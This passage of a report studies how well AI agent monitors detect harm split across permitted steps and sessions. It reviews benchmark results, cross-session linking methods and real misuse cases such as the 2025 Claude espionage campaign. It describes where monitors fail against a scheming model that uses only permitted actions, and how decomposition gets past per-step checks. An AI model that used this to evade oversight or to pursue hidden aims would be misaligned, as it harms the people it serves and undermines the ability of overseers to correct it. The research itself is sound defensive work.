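Session memory also helped. Nine models judged the agent's latest action with and without the rest of the session, and all nine had a higher AUC on decomposition with it, by 0.02 to 0.07. The gain is modest because the monitor already did well without memory, catching 78% of harmful decompositions with Gemma, so some of the actions in them must have looked harmful. Each of the user's requests looks harmless on its own, but the agent's responses include steps such as logging in with a stolen password, which a per-step check could catch.

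The false-positive limit of 10% is also generous. With the office agent's 10,000 harmless sessions and 20 leaks, a monitor at this limit would raise about 1,000 false alarms to find 19 leaks, even if its recall were as high as in the benchmark. Pramod and colleagues tried to hold false positives to 2% for three main monitors on both threats. In five of the six cases no threshold achieved this, because too many harmless trajectories had received the highest possible score. Four of the nine prompts from Chen and colleagues could not meet even the 10% limit on decomposition with Gemma. All four included worked examples, which Chen and colleagues had found helpful, although Pramod and colleagues sampled the monitor's answers differently.

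Their results do support the claim that a monitor that uses little compute can be enough to detect decomposition. Asking Qwen3.6 to reason at length before scoring made its output 38 to 113 times as long and slightly lowered its AUC. With Gemma, longer reasoning raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.04 and made the output 49 to 80 times as long.

Real sessions may be harder to monitor than these, because the standard trajectories average about 30 messages, while a real request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) varied the length of agent sessions from 2 to 64 turns. Two of its seven monitors were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. An operator would therefore have to test a monitor on sessions as long as those it will be used on.

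### Early flags and late flags

No monitor timed its flags well on decomposition. The best one placed its first flag in the harm window in 50% of harmful trajectories with Gemma and 54% with Qwen3.6.

Even these figures are optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose each monitor's threshold with hindsight, picking the one that gave the best timing within the 10% limit. When they set thresholds in advance, using separate harmless trajectories, the share fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The best monitor with Gemma then reached 38%. The monitor that judged each action using the whole session reached only 21%, compared with 33% for the monitor that saw each action alone. With Qwen3.6, the whole-session monitor did better, at 40% compared with 36%. Session memory therefore did not reliably improve timing, although it clearly improved recall.

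A larger monitor did not solve the problem either. Between the smallest and largest of four Qwen3.5 models, the share of first flags that fell in the window rose from 26% to 94% on injection, but only from 47% to 52% on decomposition.

Late flags would be a more serious failure than early ones. Stopping the session does not recover financial data that has already reached the attacker, and it cannot undo a sent email or many kinds of deletion. A late flag can still help the operator revoke the agent's access and warn the people affected. If the model was scheming, the flag would also be evidence about every other copy of that model. In these tests, however, the monitors flagged at most 3% of harmful trajectories late, and nearly all the mistimed flags were early.

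Many of the early flags were reasonable. Of the 21 that Pramod and colleagues examined, 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting the deceptive email or looking for a target's credentials. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was a little late, and only one had no harmful content behind it. Stopping the session at any of these points would have prevented the later harm, so the 50% does not mean that half of the attacks got through.

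The drawback of an early flag is weaker evidence. A reviewer who receives a draft email has to decide whether anyone meant to send it. Sessions that begin the same way can also end without harm, as in the copies where the agent refused at the point where it would first have done harm. Monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies with most models, and the monitor that judged overall intent flagged 82% to 99% with nine of the ten models that ran it. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged no more than 10% of ordinary harmless trajectories. The user in the copies did want something harmful, so an operator might welcome some of these alarms. But a takeover adviser whose staff handle confidential terms all day would probably get more false alarms than a benchmark of ordinary tasks suggests.

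Monitors can flag harm on time more easily when it has a clear beginning. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on coding agents that depart from their task at one labelled step. GPT-4.1 mini, which judged each step with the earlier ones in view, flagged 95.4% of 108 harmful trajectories and 5.6% of 108 harmless counterparts. In 89% of the harmful trajectories it flagged, the first flag came at the labelled step or within the next three. A list of 847 text patterns flagged 86% of the harmful trajectories but also 78% of the harmless ones, and its timing was no better than chance.

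Even GPT-4.1 mini had more trouble with subtle harm. Among the cases it caught, it flagged all of the destructive actions on time, but only 78% of the data thefts and 72% of the cases in which the agent gained extra permissions. When an agent splits harm into smaller steps, the point at which the harm begins is even less clear, which probably explains much of the poor timing in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark.

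*DreamGuard* (2026) presents a monitor that accumulates weak warning signs over a session, and reports 96.3% on a measure of intervening before the first hazardous action. That measure counts early intervention as a success, whereas scoring by the harm window gives it no credit, so the same monitor could do well on one and badly on the other. Which measure is fairer depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes the operator.

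### When the aim belongs to the agent

In the decomposition tests, the plan comes from the user, and some monitors react mostly to what the user writes. As a check on their data, Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 harmful trajectories. The monitor that judged overall intent flagged 40 of them, and in 34 of those 40 the first message it flagged was the user's. An employee whose agent is scheming sends only ordinary requests, so much of what triggers this monitor would be missing.

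The actions would still be in the session, because the leak cannot happen without them. The injection results are encouraging because the user is honest in those trajectories too, and monitors that judged actions caught nearly all the harm. But in those trajectories the monitor could compare the action with the planted instruction, and the harm took only one decision.

In the decomposition trajectories, Pramod and colleagues showed the agent, Gemma, the harmful goal so that it would interpret ambiguous requests correctly, and it sometimes acted on the goal before the user asked. They then removed the goal from the instructions for the 50 regenerated trajectories, and the monitor's results hardly changed. It flagged 40 instead of 42, and its AUC after eight messages was 0.881 instead of 0.885. So the monitor was not just detecting signs that the agent knew the goal. But Gemma, unlike a scheming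 model, had no reason to hide anything.

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, come closer to the scheming case. They collected 7,500 trajectories from agents running on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in five environments. In half of the trajectories, the agent had a secret harmful task alongside its ordinary one. In one example, which closely resembles the office leak, the agent has to schedule a meeting by email while secretly forwarding confidential emails to an outsider. The researchers removed the secret instruction and the agent's reasoning before a monitor read the trajectory, so the monitor had to rely on the user's messages, the tool calls and their outputs.

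The two best monitors reached an average recall of 85% and 87% over false-positive rates from 0 to 20% of trajectories, where guessing would give 10%. Successful monitors often detected needlessly complicated code, or a mismatch between what the agent told the user and what it did. This is good evidence that a session monitor can find a hidden aim from actions alone, even when the session contains no suspicious request or planted text.

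Trying 15 monitor prompts on three models worked about as well as much more elaborate tuning. The researchers had chosen their prompts using artificial trajectories, so they also tuned a monitor on 1,000 trajectories from the test environments. It reached only 81%, which suggests that the artificial data was not the main obstacle to better results.

The secret tasks were easier to spot than a careful plan of permitted actions would be. Storf and colleagues chose egregious ones, such as running a malicious script or disabling a safety log, where a single action can reveal the secret task. They did not ask the agents to divide the harm into harmless-looking steps. They also excluded about 49% of the trajectories with a secret task because the agent had failed to complete it, and these might have been easier or harder to catch. The monitors judged finished trajectories, so the test did not measure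 how early they could detect a secret task.

| Test | Who has the harmful aim | Is the harm spread over steps? | Where the aim could show, apart from the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues, decomposition | The user | Yes | The user's requests |
| Pramod and colleagues, injection | An outsider | Rarely | The planted text |
| Storf and colleagues | The agent, by instruction | Not by design | The agent's messages and code comments |
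| A scheming model that uses only permitted actions | The agent | Yes | Possibly nowhere |

*How three tests compare with the scheming case.*

Pramod and colleagues also note that studies where the agent itself is the adversary report far more evasion than they found in a small test on their own trajectories.

Some trajectories in the benchmark may resemble the missing case. In 105 of the 1,164 harmful decompositions, the model that labelled them found no action that was harmful in itself. Some of these may contain no real harm, but others may be harm made up entirely of acceptable steps, like the office leak. Without an action that is harmful in itself, the harm window has no opening message, so Pramod and colleagues left all 105 out of their recall and timing figures. The 94% recall therefore applies to sessions that contain at least one plainly harmful action.

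## Tests of monitors that link sessions and accounts

A session monitor checks each session separately. If an agent reads the deal file in one session and emails the partner in another, each session contains only half of the leak, and both halves may look like ordinary work. A cross-session monitor must therefore first group related sessions, which it can do by account, by similarity of requests, or by shared files and credentials. Nearly all the tests use accounts or similarity, because their adversary is a person who misuses a model provider's service. Shared files and credentials may be a better way to link the sessions of a scheming model inside one firm, but there is far less evidence about them.

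### A record for each account

In the simplest arrangement, a provider can trace all of a user's requests to one account. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement with biology questions that leading models refuse to answer. The researchers had a model split the questions into harmless-looking parts. A safety classifier that judged one prompt at a time could barely distinguish these parts from the parts of permitted questions, with an AUC of 0.60. Training the classifier on similar examples raised the AUC to 0.76.

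Their alternative keeps a list, for each user, of up to 30 prompts that the classifier rated most suspicious. A model then reads the list and decides whether the user is working towards something harmful. With Llama 3 70B as the reader, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for lists. With the trained classifier as the reader, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the list was more useful to the model that was better at reasoning.

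Even so, at a setting that caught 90% of harmful users, between 81% and 87% of the users flagged were harmless. The study calls these figures false-positive rates, but they are shares of flagged users (one minus the precision). The share of all harmless users who were flagged would be lower.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, keep an inventory instead of a list of suspicious prompts. After each session, a model reads what the assistant produced and marks which items it contains from a list of capabilities. A capability might be a web page that collects passwords, or an email that asks people to enter them. Experts write the list and specify which items each kind of attack needs. If vⱼ is the row of ones and zeros for session j, the account's inventory is

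V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ,

where ∨ gives 1 if either entry is 1. Suppose an attack needs four items, and three sessions produce 1000, 0100 and 1000. The inventory is then 1100, or two items out of four. Magnet flags the account once the inventory covers a chosen fraction of the items for any one attack. Harmless sessions cannot dilute the inventory, because Magnet never removes an item.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other monitors on 336 scenarios, half of them harmful. The harmless half mixed ordinary ChatGPT conversations with failed attacks.

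| What the monitor judges | Harmful scenarios caught, of 168 | Harmless scenarios flagged, of 168 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 75 | 3 | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 121 | 7 | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| The inventory of capabilities (Magnet) | 126 | 6 | 75.0% | 95.5% |

*Results from Isak and Dressman. The counts and Magnet's precision follow from the percentages they published.*

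Linking the sessions made a large difference to recall, but the kind of record mattered little. Magnet caught only five more scenarios than the monitor that kept 20 messages. When Isak and Dressman tried to defeat these two monitors, recall fell from 73% to 66% for Magnet and from 59% to 43% for the 20-message monitor.

The precision was high because half of the scenarios were harmful. With 20 harmful accounts among 10,000 harmless ones, the same rates would give 15 correct flags and about 357 false ones, a precision of 4%. The test also covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and a crude incendiary weapon, and assumed that each attacker used a single account. An inventory written by experts can't detect an attack that none of them has thought of.

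Magnet's one clear advantage against a scheming model is that it reads the assistant's output and ignores the reasons a user gives. It would still be a poor way to find the office leak, because summarising deal terms and writing to outside partners are the office agent's job. An honest agent's inventory would also contain both within days.

A permanent inventory can also fill up by chance. Suppose an attack needs three items, and each harmless session has an independent 1% chance of adding any one of them. The share of honest accounts with all three is

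(1 − 0.99²⁰)³ ≈ 0.6% after 20 sessions, and (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰)³ ≈ 65% after 200.

An operator could let items expire after a few weeks, at the price of missing slower plans.

### Linking accounts by what they ask

A record for each account is little help if someone spreads a harmful task over many accounts that nothing visibly connects. Brown and colleagues designed their 2026 monitor for this situation. It groups requests by content as they arrive, whoever sent them, in five steps:

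1. A small language model reads the new request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts on similar matters have similar vectors. The monitor compares this vector, e, with the centre cⱼ of each existing cluster and picks the cluster with the largest product e · cⱼ. If even that product is below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster.
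3. The cluster stores its suspicious requests in order of their scores and discards duplicates.
4. The monitor calls a judge if the new request has a high score that falls short of outright refusal. It also calls the judge if the cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests and their highest scores add up to more than a threshold.
5. The judge reads the new request next to the most suspicious earlier ones, and allows or refuses it. Its instructions tell it to treat related steps in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition in one.

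Suppose the monitor refuses any request that scores at least 0.8, and calls the judge when a cluster's top three scores total at least 1.2. Three requests in one cluster, each from a different account, score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.45. A standard monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, would allow all three. Here their scores total 1.35, so the latest request goes to the judge. This pools weak evidence much as in the forty-step calculation earlier, but only across similar requests. The judge and the model that gives the scores are both GPT-4.1 mini, but the judge reads more evidence.

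The clusters keep the monitor fast. Comparing a new request with every earlier transcript takes time proportional to the number of transcripts, and regrouping all the transcripts takes time proportional to the square of that number. Comparing the request with the cluster centres takes far fewer steps, because there are far fewer clusters than transcripts. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests. The longer delays mainly affected the few requests that went to the judge.

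Brown and colleagues tested the monitor by hiding split-up cybersecurity tasks among harmless conversations from coding and web agents. As before, a campaign counts as caught if even one of its harmful requests is refused.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
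| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With clusters | 85.0% | 4.30% |

*Results from Brown and colleagues at several settings of the two monitors.*

The clusters also led to earlier detection. At the larger scale, the study's measure of time to detection fell by about 30%, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. The monitor with clusters caught 85.0% of campaigns, compared with 68.3% for the standard monitor. The measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, so part of the drop comes from catching more campaigns.

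A false-positive rate of 1.47% means 14,700 false alarms in every million harmless conversations. A person spending five minutes on each would need 1,225 hours to review them. If 20 campaigns were also hidden among the million conversations, the monitor with clusters would catch about 13 of them, and the standard monitor 11. Catching 17 would mean 43,000 false alarms with clusters and 90,100 without. The clusters are worth having at these rates, but neither version could refuse requests automatically without annoying many honest users.

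Real traffic may be even less favourable, since harmful conversations are probably rarer than one in a hundred. Brown and colleagues report that clustering's advantage shrinks as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. They write that their approach "does not solve" distributed cyber misuse, and that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

Over two months, six testers with full access to the monitor tried to get harmful tasks past it. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. A longer current conversation also helped, but only up to a few thousand tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Related sessions therefore added evidence beyond what the monitor got from a longer look at one session, at least when people kept returning to the same task.

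Linking requests by similarity can cause problems for honest people who work on sensitive subjects. Pooling scores helps much less when the scores share a harmless cause, and requests in a cluster are likely to share one. A hundred security engineers testing their own firms' systems might all get moderate scores and land in the same cluster. The judge would then have to recognise that their work is legitimate. Brown and colleagues warn in the judge's instructions that the test's policy can block legitimate defensive work.

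*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) uses an adapted version of this monitor to examine another limit, which better clustering would not remove. The accounts in a cluster may belong to people who combine their answers somewhere else, or to strangers who never meet. The study changes only which of these is true and keeps the visible requests the same. A monitor that has only the requests cannot distinguish the two cases.

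### Choosing what the judge reads

Current models can read very long inputs, so a provider might skip the selection and give a judge everything. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this with CSTM-Bench, a set of 54 artificial scenarios. Each scenario is a series of sessions with an agent, such as a customer-support assistant or a code reviewer, and the agent's written instructions define what it may do.

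Attacks occur in 26 of the scenarios. In one, the agent reads a configuration file in an early session, summarises it in a later one and finally sends the summary to an outside address. Another 14 scenarios contain only routine work.

The remaining 14 are harmless but look like attacks. Some contain a long run of approvals followed by one more request for approval. In others, parallel agents each receive half of an instruction, and only the combination looks coordinated. The user's final request is always within the agent's permissions, so any flag is a false alarm. These cases make the benchmark more informative than one whose harmless cases are all routine work, because honest projects also spread related steps over many sessions.

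Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each scenario in three ways, reading either each session separately, the full log of all sessions, or a buffer of the 50 messages that a ranking program selected as most informative. Azarafrooz also prepared a second version of the attacks in which single sessions revealed less. In 12 of these attacks, the judge that read each session separately found nothing suspicious.

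| What the judge reads | First version: attacks caught, of 26 | Second version: caught, of the 14 with a suspicious session | Second version: caught, of the other 12 | Routine scenarios flagged, of 14 | Look-alikes flagged, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| The full log | 23 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| A buffer of 50 messages | 25 | 13 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

*Results on CSTM-Bench, worked out from the figures Azarafrooz reports.*

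In the first version, the judge caught every attack from single sessions, so the wider view could not improve recall. It did reduce false alarms. With the buffer, the judge flagged no routine scenarios and three look-alikes instead of nine.

The 12 attacks without a suspicious session test linking most directly. The judge caught five of them with the full log and six with the buffer, so linking helped, but at least half went undetected. The buffer's advantage over the full log came almost entirely from the other 14 attacks. With the full log, the judge missed six attacks that it had caught from a single session, apparently because it overlooked the suspicious session among many harmless ones. Lack of space was not the cause, since the longest log filled only about 15% of the model's context window.

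With only 14 scenarios, three false alarms are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 48%. Azarafrooz recommends treating all the results as rough indications because they come from artificial data, one family of models and untuned prompts. Isak and Dressman's monitor with 20 stored messages uses the same basic design, and its results also suggest that a well-chosen extract is useful.

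Evidence about coding agents is similar. According to Pramod and colleagues, Hills et al. (2026) found that giving a monitor more history was not enough on its own to catch an agent with a hidden side task, but that a monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicion did better.

The benchmark is less informative about a scheming model, because its judges read the users' messages, not the agent's actions. An honest employee's messages would contain no trace of the model's plan. The one attack the buffer missed in the first version involved several agents quietly coordinating, and Azarafrooz argues that no selection of user messages could reveal it.

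### When one model runs every session

A provider whose users are strangers has to work out which accounts belong to the same person. But when a firm has a scheming model, that model may have run every session, so linking sessions by identity doesn't help the firm find the few that serve a hidden plan.

One way to pick them out is by their habits. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, tried to link the sessions of separate agents inside one organisation, using a gateway that all the agents' traffic passed through. Their adversary is an outsider who sends related attacks to several agents. For each pair of sessions, they calculated

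link score = 0.6 × similarity of tool use + 0.4 × similarity of writing.

They also measured timing, but gave it no weight because it did not help. The score distinguished same-campaign pairs from different-campaign pairs with an AUC of 0.82. Linking sessions by comparing the suspicion scores from ordinary session monitors gave a best AUC of 0.52, close to guessing. Two unrelated sessions can look equally suspicious, so a monitor that stores only a score for each session discards most of the evidence about which ones belong together.

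Part of the 0.82 AUC came from recognising the attacker's style. In a harder test, Park and colleagues compared sessions by one attacker in different styles with sessions by different attackers in the same style. The AUC fell to 0.60, although tool use alone still gave 0.69.

This method would probably transfer badly to the office. It compares the writing in prompts, which would come from honest employees, so similar writing would link one employee's sessions whatever the model did in them. Similar tool use would link sessions with similar tasks. The number of comparisons is also a problem, because 1,000 sessions form 499,500 pairs, and wrongly linking just 1% of them would create about 5,000 false links.

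Shared objects look more promising, because a model that reads the deal terms in one session and sends them in another needs somewhere to keep them in between. Azarafrooz's examples include an agent's long-term memory, a database row, a file in a shared folder and a queue of scheduled jobs. The office agent might copy the terms into a project note in the morning and use the note in an email to the partner in the afternoon. If the firm logs which sessions write and read each file, a monitor can connect the two sessions through the note, even though the employees' requests have nothing in common.

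This also narrows the search. If the agent runs 10,000 sessions a year, there are about 50 million pairs of sessions. If 12 sessions handled the deal file or something copied from it, and 30 emailed the partner, only 360 pairs include one of each. Most of those pairs will be legitimate, because staff who work on a deal write to the partner about it, but a reviewer or a stronger model could read them all.

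Labels could make the reading unnecessary. If the note keeps the deal file's confidentiality label when it is stored, a mandatory permitted-flow rule blocks the afternoon email without any suspicion score. But Azarafrooz warns that stored data often carries no record of where it came from, so a secret that an agent has summarised in neutral prose can later pass for ordinary text. A firm would have to set up label tracking before it had any reason for suspicion.

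Credentials can also link sessions, if the firm issues each one for a narrow use. A password that one project uses links the few sessions that used it, but a service account that every agent shares links all of them, so it can't show which sessions belong together. Isak and Dressman point out that long-term memory gives a defender a convenient place to look for accumulated misuse, but harmful material can also persist there.

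Isak and Dressman distinguish harm that stays in something the defender controls, such as a codebase, from harm that the attacker carries away piece by piece. If an agent has weakened a program over ten sessions, a reviewer can use the code history to compare the program before the first change with the program after the last one. The reviewer doesn't need to know which sessions belonged together, because the code contains their combined effect. But the reviewer may still miss the harm. In an earlier benchmark that Isak and Dressman describe, model reviewers approved about one in four of the vulnerable changes that coding agents had produced.

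In the office leak, the pieces end up together in the partner's inbox, which the firm doesn't control, so the firm would have to work out from its own records what the partner had received. Cross-session logs are therefore most valuable when information leaves in small amounts, and least necessary when the damage is to something the firm keeps.

Several instances of a model might also pursue the same aim without exchanging anything, if each could arrive at the same plan. A monitor would then have no shared note to find, but a record of everything sent to the same partner could still connect their actions. None of these studies tested linking sessions by shared files, credentials or code history against a model with its own aim, so the argument for these links is based on how the sessions work rather than on measured recall.

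### What linking costs in privacy

To link strangers' accounts reliably, a provider needs information that is hard to change. Isak and Dressman suggest payment methods, device fingerprints, login tokens and internet addresses. Brown and colleagues suggested in 2025 that stricter identity or payment checks would make it harder to switch accounts, and noted that banks already have to identify their customers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* acknowledges that stronger identity checks reduce access and privacy. People who lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous could lose access, and the provider would hold a record of who asked what.

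Grouping requests by similarity doesn't require users' names, but it still gives them little privacy. In the monitor with clusters, the judge reads extracts from other users' conversations to decide about one user's request. A user may therefore receive a refusal partly because of what strangers wrote, and the provider could not fully explain the decision without revealing those strangers' requests. If people review the alarms, false ones intrude further on users' privacy.

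An employer, by contrast, already controls the accounts and holds the logs, so it has no strangers to identify, and it can tell its staff what it monitors. But a joint record of every session shows what each employee worked on, when, and what they asked. Park and colleagues caution that even their numerical fingerprints can encode the writing habits of a person or a team. They advise organisations to restrict access, keep as little data as possible for as short a time as possible, and avoid linking sessions across separate customers without explicit rules. They also recommend using the links to decide which sessions an analyst should read, rather than to block anything automatically.

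A firm worried about its model can collect less data than one worried about its staff. The monitor needs a record of which files the agent opened, what labels they carried and where the agent sent data, but not of which employee made the request. The firm could replace names with codes and keep session text locked until an alert justified opening it.

Confidentiality between clients is harder to protect. A joint log at a takeover adviser would contain the secrets of competing clients, which Brewer and Nash's rule is meant to keep apart, and anyone who reviewed its alerts could read both sides. The firm could run a separate monitor for each client, but it would then miss a plan that spanned clients. Or it could let software compare all clients' records and limit each human reviewer to one side, but then nobody could check all the evidence behind an alert that involved both.

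## Cases in which people split harm into permitted steps

In the tests of linked monitoring, the researchers built the campaigns themselves and knew which sessions were part of them. In real cases, investigators have to notice that something is wrong before they can start linking the steps. AI companies have published some real cases since 2025. US banks have a much longer record of people dividing large cash deposits into small ones to hide them. People did the planning in all these cases, so the cases are evidence about splitting and detection rather than about models' aims.

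### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

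The group's operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. A program built around Claude divided each attack into tasks such as scanning a network, testing a password or extracting data. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work. The program kept track of each attack and combined the results from separate sessions, so no session had to contain the whole plan.

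According to Anthropic, Claude coordinated the attack by handing tasks to other instances of Claude. A commercial model in 2025 could therefore already manage an attack split into smaller tasks when people asked it to. It is still unclear whether a model would do so for an aim of its own.

The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the record of a December 2025 hearing, gives more details. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, testified that the attackers had used many accounts, each running separate instances of the model on parts of the attacks. He said the parts often seemed benign but formed a malicious pattern when put together.

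It is less clear how Anthropic first noticed the campaign. Brown and colleagues write that it combined evidence from separate sessions, but Anthropic's own descriptions are less specific. Its report attributes the detection to the "sustained nature" of the attack, and Graham testified that one of several automated systems triggered a human investigation. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the campaign, banned accounts as they found them and notified affected organisations. They must have connected accounts to do this, but neither the report nor Graham's testimony says that the first detection relied on combined evidence.

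Graham testified that the alarm came within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, but individual intrusions took much less time. In one example from Anthropic, Claude went from scanning a target to gaining a foothold in one to four hours. In another, it copied a database and sorted the contents in two to six hours. The investigation may have protected later targets, but it came too late for the organisations that the group had already stolen from.

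The campaign's large scale also made it easier to notice than many others would be. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. The office agent would need only two tool calls to leak the deal terms, so an alarm that responds to sustained activity would probably miss the leak.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, people split the work across sessions, accounts or AI providers.

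| Operation | How people spread the work | How Anthropic found it | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance software for missiles, in Yemen | Over many sessions | Internal investigation into suspected weapons work | A test launch, which apparently failed |
| Malware for spying on Iranians | Over small sessions and 16 single-user organisations | Not stated | The operator had built malware and fake login pages |
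| Fake political news in Bangladesh | Over 29 accounts run by one person | Internal investigation | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Over several sessions, and apparently over two AI providers | Tip from OpenAI | Posts online, with no sign of a real audience |
| Platform for virus researchers in unsupported countries | Over several AI providers | A classifier blocked one request | Research under way |
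| Bulk copying of Claude's reasoning by operators linked to Alibaba | Over thousands of accounts | Account data and irregular activity, by Anthropic's general description | More than 151 million exchanges in three months |

*Six operations described by Anthropic. It does not assert that the virus researchers intended harm.*

The malware case resembles the laboratory results on refusals. Claude refused nine of the operator's ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently once the operator broke the work into smaller tasks. In the missile case, the safeguards blocked many requests but not all, and no single session revealed the full intent.

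In the Alibaba case, the misuse was easier to see in the total activity than in any one account. The operators were collecting Claude's answers to train other models, so the harm came from the quantity. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is an average of at most about 860 per account, which may not look extraordinary for someone running coding agents, but the total is far more than any ordinary customer would need.

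To compute such a total, a provider has to know which accounts belong together, and an account doesn't reliably show who is using it. Anthropic found one account that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, and a record kept for that account would have mixed their requests together. In another case, a political hacker used only stolen access keys for a month, so per-account records would have attributed the hacker's requests to the keys' owners.

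Investigators sometimes found better links in what the users were building. About 70 fake news sites looked independent, but they shared hosting that led back to a single Claude account. On one day, the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. In another case, two Iranian surveillance units with no shared code or staff used 16 accounts between them, and both built tools for the same central database. These examples support linking sessions through shared objects, although an investigator who already suspects someone has a much easier search than a monitor that has to check everyone.

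### The first clue

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Where the 2026 report describes how a case began, the first clue was often a single suspicious item or a tip. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI tipped it off about a returning offender on OpenAI's platform. A research group that studies Russian influence in Africa alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

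The virus case began with one request for help with a grant application. A classifier blocked it, and Anthropic investigated further because it was worried about the subject and the institution involved. The check on that single request gave investigators a place to start, and they found a platform that served dozens of researchers.

Per-step checks are worth keeping because a plan that needs a hundred actions may include one that a check blocks, and a reviewer can then go back through the other 99. A scheming model that takes only permitted actions would give the reviewer no blocked action to start from, and an outside partner could not easily warn the firm unless the harm was already visible elsewhere.

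People also left evidence by stating their purpose. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to request quotes, draft tender documents and look up suppliers. Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane, which makes such activity hard to identify. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. The operator in Bangladesh named a program "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

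These users had to give Claude enough information to get useful work from it, and some also had to report to a superior. A scheming model wouldn't need to explain its plan to another person, so its messages and files could lack the plain statements of purpose that helped investigators in these cases.

When work is split across AI providers, each one sees even less of the evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic found a network of dating apps that used Claude to run more than 4,700 false personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Other companies' models suggested replies for paid human staff and produced profile pictures. Each conversation with Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed that paying users were being deceived. Anthropic shared what it found with the other providers, as OpenAI had done in the Kenyan case. A firm that uses models from several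 providers could avoid part of this problem by keeping its own log of every tool call.

### What happened after detection

Banning accounts often did not stop the work. The operator of the virus-research platform regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform further under new identities. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts in the Alibaba case, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. The missile developers had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude, so losing their accounts did not end the programme.

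Detection sometimes came early. People who run influence operations use Claude to prepare material before they publish it, so Anthropic can sometimes intervene before an operation gains an audience. Most of the political content it discovered drew little or no real engagement. An operation that spends ten weeks building websites leaves more time to intervene than a three-hour break-in. A joined record can therefore prevent more harm when the preparation takes longer and the monitor covers more of it.

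A firm that discovered a scheming model could withdraw it from all its sessions at once, whereas a hostile customer who is banned can open another account. The firm would still have to recover whatever the model had already sent out and undo any changes it had made.

### Cash deposits below the reporting limit

For decades, the Bank Secrecy Act, a US law of 1970, and the Treasury's rules under it have required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If the rules applied only to each transaction alone, they would be easy to avoid, because a person could make two deposits of $9,000 and neither would be reported. The rules therefore require a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day.

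Suppose a customer deposits $9,000 at one branch on Tuesday morning and $9,000 at another that afternoon. If the bank knows both deposits are for the same person, it must report the total of $18,000. If the second deposit comes on Wednesday instead, neither day's total exceeds the limit. The daily total has the same weakness as the cap on payments per session in the earlier example.

Adding up deposits over a longer period would catch more splitting, but it would also flag more honest businesses. A restaurant that deposits $3,000 in cash every day never reaches the daily limit but would exceed a weekly limit of $10,000 on the fourth day, so the bank would report its ordinary takings every week.

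Congress dealt with this gap in 1986 by making it a separate offence to divide transactions in order to avoid a report. This offence is called structuring (31 U.S.C. § 5324). It applies even if the money is honestly earned and each deposit would otherwise be lawful. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the person meant to avoid the report.

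Deposit amounts alone may not prove that someone is splitting up a larger sum. A shop that takes in $9,000 a day and a person dividing up a suitcase of cash can produce the same list of deposits. To tell them apart, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the shop's sales records or what the customer told the bank cashier. A monitor faces the same difficulty when an honest project and a harmful plan consist of the same tool calls.

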